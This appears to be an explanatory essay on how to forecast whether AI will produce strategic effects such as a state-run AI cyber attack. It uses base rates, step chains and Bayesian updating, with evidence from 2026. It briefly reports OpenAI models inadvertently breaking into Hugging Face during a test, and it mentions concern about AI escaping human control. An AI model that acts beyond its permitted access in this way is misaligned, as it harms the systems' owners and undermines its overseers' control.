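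State of AI predicted that AI would run a cyber attack and that governments would treat it as an emergency. Only the first part came true. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to carry out 80–90% of a hacking campaign. Governments did not treat this attack as an emergency, and the UN Security Council had discussed AI security only in a scheduled session.

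### Whether the errors run in opposite directions

People have often, but not reliably, underestimated what AI can do. Superforecasters, the experts in the 2022 tournament and most of the researchers surveyed in 2024 expected too little. But the AI Digest's respondents were about right on benchmarks, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress on software repair than occurred. The size and even the direction of the error depend on who was asked and when, so forecasters cannot apply a single correction.

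There is much less evidence that forecasts overestimate strategic effect. Only one recent forecast, State of AI's, clearly predicted more strategic effect than has occurred so far, and its deadline may not have passed. The Pew respondents who expected a devastating cyber attack by 2025 are a second example, although that question was not specifically about AI. Even if forecasters were equally likely to overestimate or underestimate, two misses would both be overestimates a quarter of the time.

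But some evidence makes it hard to argue that people generally exaggerate AI's dangers. The *AI 2027* tracker found that the scenario's predictions about security and government were coming true earlier than those about general capabilities. In particular, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws about a year before the scenario's fictional AI was supposed to have similar skill. In the AI Digest's survey, the median respondent gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models help people build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, but OpenAI raised it. Neither example is a strategic effect in the sense of claim (a), because finding a flaw or raising a risk rating does not disable anything.

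A better test would be to ask the same people for dated probabilities about both capabilities and their effects on states. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could eventually provide such a test, since it has already run a survey on security and geopolitics. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), its members think a major harmful event caused by AI is more likely than not by 2050, but it is far too early to score that forecast.

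### Why benchmark skill may not carry over to states

In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later forecast the benchmarks about equally well. According to Epoch AI, this is because people can agree about future scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects human-level AI to take decades, disagree mainly about what the scores mean. A good score on RE-Bench, for instance, does not show that AI can do a researcher's whole job, because the benchmark consists of tidy research problems with quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

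A benchmark also stays the same as AI systems improve, apart from occasional new questions, whereas states respond to those improvements. A navy that fears AI tracking can change how its submarines move, and a government can decide that a hacking campaign does not justify a crisis. O'Hanlon concluded from his earlier forecasts that he could partly foresee what scientists would invent, but found it much harder to predict what military organisations would do with it. Forecasters also had trouble predicting what AI companies would do. Many underestimated scores on Cybench because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish evidence that their models were good at hacking.

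A wrong forecast of AI capabilities does not show that a forecast of their strategic effects is also wrong. *International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, treats AI progress and its geopolitical effects as two separate uncertainties. For example, an analyst in 2022 might give a 10% chance that AI will be able to run a complex cyber attack by 2026, and a 40% chance that, if it can, such an attack will cause a two-week national blackout by 2040. Another might give 90% and 5%. If we ignore other causes of a blackout, their forecasts of one are almost the same, at 4% and 4.5%.

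Suppose AI then acquires the capability on time. The second analyst gets a Brier score of 0.01 on that question and the first gets 0.81. If both keep their other beliefs, the first should now put the chance of a blackout at 40% and the second at 5%. The second analyst's excellent score is no evidence that 5% is the better figure, because the chance of a blackout now depends on how well power companies defend their networks and whether any government is willing to risk the attack.

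## Putting a probability on it and revising it

Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster has to put a probability on claim (a), that an AI system itself produces strategic effects. No single method is reliable enough to use alone, but the forecaster can use several and see where they disagree. The inputs are invented to show the arithmetic unless they come from a named source or the historical record.

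The forecaster first defines the event. Between the start of 2027 and the end of 2036, will a state carry out an AI-enabled attack that leaves at least half the people in a country of more than ten million without electricity, mobile communications or electronic payments for 14 days in a row? The attack counts only if no foreign army entered the country first and if, by the end of 2041, the attacked country's government has published a finding that a state was responsible and that AI systems carried out most steps of the attack.

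### Two starting points

One possible reference class is new kinds of strategic weapon. Since 1901, only nuclear weapons have clearly met the definition. One case in 126 years is a rate of 0.8% a year, or about an 8% chance of another over ten years.

Another is cyber attacks by states. Take 20 years as an illustrative figure for how long states have been able to attack infrastructure through computer networks. No publicly known attack has reached the threshold. Under Laplace's rule of succession, after n years without an event, the chance of at least one in the next m years is

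m / (n + m + 1)

With n = 20 and m = 10, this is 10/31, or 32%. A constant risk of 3.8% a year would give the same total. The figure is high because under the rule every yearly risk from 0 to 100% is initially equally plausible, and 20 years without the event are too few to rule out moderately high risks.

Neither class fits well. Nuclear weapons needed new physics and enormous factories, while an AI attack could use software that already exists. The cyber class includes attacks carried out without AI, which would not count. The forecaster therefore has a range of 8% to 32% before considering any evidence about AI. An illustrative risk of 2% a year lies between the rates for the two classes.

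### From one year to ten

At a constant 2% a year, the cumulative risk over ten years is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18.3%. But the forecaster doesn't know that the risk is 2%, or that it will stay the same. The table shows three illustrative beliefs that all imply an average yearly risk of 2%.

| Belief about the yearly risk | Chance by the end of 2031 | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| It is 2% every year | 9.6% | 18.3% |
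| There is an 80% chance that it is 0.5% and a 20% chance that it is 8% | 8.8% | 15.2% |
| It rises steadily from 0.2% in 2027 to 3.8% in 2036 | 4.9% | 18.3% |

Uncertainty about the annual rate makes the ten-year probability lower than compounding the average of the two possible rates would suggest. If the true risk is 8% a year, the attack is more likely to happen early in the decade, so the later years add less to the total.

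A risk that rises in a known way adds up to almost the same total as a constant one, but most of it comes later, which matters to anyone who plans to wait and see. Someone who holds the second belief should find five quiet years mildly reassuring, and lower the probability they give to an 8% risk from 20% to 14%. Someone who holds the third belief has less reason to be reassured, because they already expected those years to be quiet.

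There is some reason to expect the risk to rise. In April 2026 British ministers wrote to businesses that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling about every four months, rather than every eight months as before, according to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*. The risk of a successful attack could grow much more slowly, because defenders can use the same systems.

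### Breaking the event into steps

The forecaster can check the 18.3% by estimating each thing that has to happen, assuming the earlier ones already have.

| Step | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems can run most of an attack on a country's infrastructure | 90% |
| A state that has such systems decides to use them this way | 35% |
| The attack does enough damage for long enough | 25% |
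| The victim's government publishes the required finding | 50% |
| All four | 3.9% |

The first step is the easiest to support. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful capabilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

On the second step, states constantly attack one another's networks but have mostly stopped well short of this threshold. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in April 2026 that his agency was handling four nationally significant incidents a week and that most now came from hostile governments, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). That rate would be about 200 a year, but the agency reported only 80 for the year to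 August 2026, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. A forecaster would need to know why the two counts differ before using such incidents to set a base rate.

An attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 shows how demanding the third step is. Britain and EU members blamed Russia's security service for the attack, which could have cut off 500,000 people if it had succeeded, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. That is about one Pole in 75, far short of the one in two that the forecaster's question requires. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, suggests that if attackers and defenders have comparable AI tools, the advantage will shift to areas where people still add something, such as insider access or skill in attacking physical machinery through computers. If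 so, better AI alone may not raise the 25% much.

The 3.9% is less than a quarter of the 18.3%, and part of the gap may come from the method. Almost any event can be divided into more steps, and people rarely give a step a probability close to 100%. Ten steps at 80% each come to 11%, even if the event is quite likely. People also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened when estimating a later step. A government that has decided to launch such an attack probably expects it to work, so 25% may be too low for the third step.

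A chain also covers only one route to the outcome. If a state that decided to attack would try three times, with an independent 25% chance of success each time, the chance of at least one success would be 58%, and the probability of the whole chain would be 9.1%. Small differences at each step also compound quickly. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) gives an example with five steps between a crisis and nuclear strikes on the United States. Putting each step at 10% gives one chance in 100,000, while putting each at 1% gives one in ten billion.

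### Averaging several estimates

The Brier score of an averaged forecast is never worse than the average score of the individual forecasts, so the forecaster asks four colleagues to estimate the probability independently. The five illustrative answers are 4%, 9%, 15%, 25% and 38%. Their average is 18.2%, so the forecaster keeps the original estimate of 18.3%. If all five had relied on the same intelligence report, the agreement between their average and the original estimate would be much weaker evidence.

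More elaborate ways of combining forecasts work well over short periods. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) compared methods using 694,442 forecasts by 9,480 people in the Good Judgment Project, a tournament with questions about events up to about 18 months ahead. The best method gave more weight to people who had been accurate before and who updated often, then moved the average away from 50%. It beat logistic regression and Bayesian networks, which model how variables depend on one another.

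The same adjustment away from 50% would change 18.2% to 9.5%. Martin's comparison doesn't support making this adjustment, because the comparison measured how well each method ranked events that happened above events that did not, and moving every average away from 50% leaves that ranking unchanged. The weights are also hard to apply here, because nobody has a record of accuracy on ten-year questions about AI weapons.

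### Revising with Bayes' rule

New evidence should change a forecast according to how much more likely that evidence is if the event is coming than if it is not. The calculation is simplest in odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the event is coming / probability of the evidence if it is not)

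The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A probability of 18.3% means odds of 0.183/0.817, or 0.224. If a piece of evidence is twice as likely when the event is coming as when it isn't, the odds double to 0.448, and the probability becomes 0.448/1.448, or about 31%. Another piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the probability to 47% if it were independent of the first, but a second newspaper report of the same facts should not change it.

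Alarming news can have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The forecaster has to ask how likely the news would have been if no strategic attack were coming, and people frightened by a story tend to skip that question.

### The evidence from 2026

Four developments in 2026 might justify a revision. Sceptical and worried readers could reasonably give them different illustrative ratios.

| Development | Main claim it bears on | Sceptical reader | Worried reader |
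|---|---|---|---|
| More AI-assisted cyber attacks | (a) | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Weaknesses found in cryptography | (a) and (b) | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| AI models breaking into outside systems | (a) | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| AI in current wars | (c) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Probability after starting at 18.3% | | 17% | 34% |

The NCSC reported in November that attackers had used autonomous AI tools noticeably more since September. They were exploiting old weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords, and the main change was speed, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. The agency's annual report also describes attacks with AI as cheaper. The sceptic can point out that the agency had predicted this. Its forecast for the period to 2027, quoted in ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, was that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving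 existing methods. Anyone who accepted it would have expected the rise whether or not a strategic attack was coming. The worried reader thinks each cheap attempt is another chance for an attack to succeed, and notes that Horne considers AI attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure likely by 2028.

The cryptography findings are harder to judge. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The companies said they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the newer post-quantum standards, designed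 to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the laboratories had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) noted on 4 December that the National Security Agency (NSA), OpenAI and Anthropic had not publicly confirmed the request.

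Broken encryption would mostly help spies read secrets, which would not disable a power grid. It would count towards claim (a) if an attacker could forge the digital signatures that machines use to recognise genuine software updates, and then send those machines destructive updates. It would count towards claim (b), that AI alters existing strategic weapons, if a nuclear power stopped trusting the links to its own forces and changed how it would order a launch. The NSA has told operators of national security systems to adopt post-quantum encryption immediately, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

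The sceptic's ratio is below 1 because the warning may make a successful attack less likely. The two companies plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027. The cryptographer Matthew Green argued in July that AI became good at breaking codes at almost the best possible time, since the world was already replacing the old ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). The worried reader doubts that power stations and water companies will replace their equipment as quickly as two AI companies can. This reader also notes that two laboratories found weaknesses independently, which makes it more likely that a third could.

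Neither reader should revise their probability much because of the official reassurances. Constantin reports that the NCSC's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but no immediate threat. However, the NSA had briefed the NCSC, so his assessment is not independent confirmation. The companies also consulted the US government about what to disclose and when, and officials might have wanted to avoid a panic even if the danger were greater than they said.

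In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the hack as inadvertent and reports that OpenAI said it could have reacted sooner to prevent it. The incident is good evidence for the first step in the chain, that AI can run much of an attack. But the forecaster had already given that step 90%, so even complete proof could raise the total only from 18.3% to 20.3% (18.3/0.9). The incident may matter far more to a reader who worries about AI escaping human control, but that is a separate question, because an attack that no state ordered would not count here.

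Armed forces have also adopted AI quickly in current wars, including in the drone war in Ukraine and in Iran, where Claude was reportedly used for targeting. These uses make ordinary forces more effective, so they support claim (c), that AI raises national power generally, but don't change the forecast for claim (a). Even for claim (c) the evidence is mixed, because the front in Ukraine still moves slowly.

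The worried reader's 34% is probably slightly too high given that reader's own assumptions. The increase in attacks and the break-in at Hugging Face both reflect the same improvement in AI models, so multiplying their ratios counts some of the evidence twice. Treating them as one piece of evidence with a ratio of 1.3 gives 32%.

Time passing without an attack is also a reason to revise the forecast. If there is no attack in 2027 and nothing else changes, a forecaster who believes the risk is a constant 2% a year should lower the probability for the period to 2036 from 18.3% to 16.6%, because only nine years remain. Leaving it at 18.3% would mean raising the estimated yearly risk.

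### When scenarios serve better

RAND's 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, advises governments to use AGI forecasts to choose which futures to prepare for, without planning around one precise date or probability. Defence planners similarly prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. The review also argues that officials learn little from a 20% forecast, because it does not show whether their actions would change the figure. It therefore recommends conditional forecasts, as well as investments that would be useful in many futures, such as the ability to test new AI systems.

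The review suggests listing in advance the developments that would make a government reconsider its plans, such as AI systems that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. It warns against tying automatic responses to these developments, since AI has already passed several remarkable milestones without much change in policy. A forecaster can use such a list as a reminder to recalculate the probability.

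An unusual weakness of the review is that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of its first draft, even though it calls for forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. RAND's researchers directed the work and checked every citation, and they report finding no systematic bias from the models' errors.

Scenarios are most useful when experts disagree so widely that an average would mean little. The Carnegie Endowment found such disagreement in three workshops in 2024. The 36 participants, who were nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters, considered hypothetical crises in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance that it would escalate from each of six levels to the next, up to a nuclear attack on a US state, and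 could add routes that skipped levels.

For one of the Chinese crises, participants' estimates of the chance of such an attack differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once a second, an attack would occur after about 11 seconds on average by one participant's figures, and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's. The experts' fields did not explain the differences. Participants emphasised how uncertain escalation was, yet the average participant put about 70–75% of the risk of such an attack on a single route. They disagreed about which route was most likely, favouring at least five different ones for each crisis.

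The organisers still oppose giving up on forecasting. They think the disagreement reflects how little anyone understands escalation, and leaders act on probabilities whether or not the numbers are good. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, US intelligence in 2022 estimated a 50% chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson, and American diplomats then warned Moscow against using them. The organisers want intelligence agencies to give leaders the range of individual estimates along with any agreed figure, and leaders to ask each adviser which route to war they have in mind.

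This advice applies most directly to claim (b), where the danger is that AI makes a nuclear crisis harder to control. The forecaster's five figures for claim (a) are much closer together, ranging from 4% to 38%. But they were invented, and real experts might disagree far more.

But a ministry can't decide how much to spend from scenarios alone, because it can't prepare fully for every plausible future. Suppose a strategic attack would cost a country $100 billion and a stock of spare electrical equipment would reduce the damage by 20%. The stock is then worth $20 billion multiplied by the probability of the attack. If it costs $1 billion, it is worth buying at any probability above 5%. Both reference classes gave higher probabilities than that, so the purchase is justified whichever one the ministry uses. If the stock costs $4 billion, the probability has to exceed 20%, so it is worth buying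 at the worried reader's 34% but not at the sceptic's 17%.

### A checklist for someone else's forecast

1. Do the written terms include a date, a threshold and a way to settle the answer?
2. Which past cases did the forecaster start from, and what would another reasonable choice have given?
3. Is the figure a yearly risk or a total, and does it allow for doubt about the rate?
4. If it comes from a chain of steps, did the forecaster assume at each step that the earlier ones had happened, and count other routes?
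5. How many people made separate estimates, and how far apart were they?
6. How likely was the latest evidence if the event is not coming?
7. What would make the forecaster change the figure, and by how much?
8. Would any other figure in the plausible range lead to a different decision?
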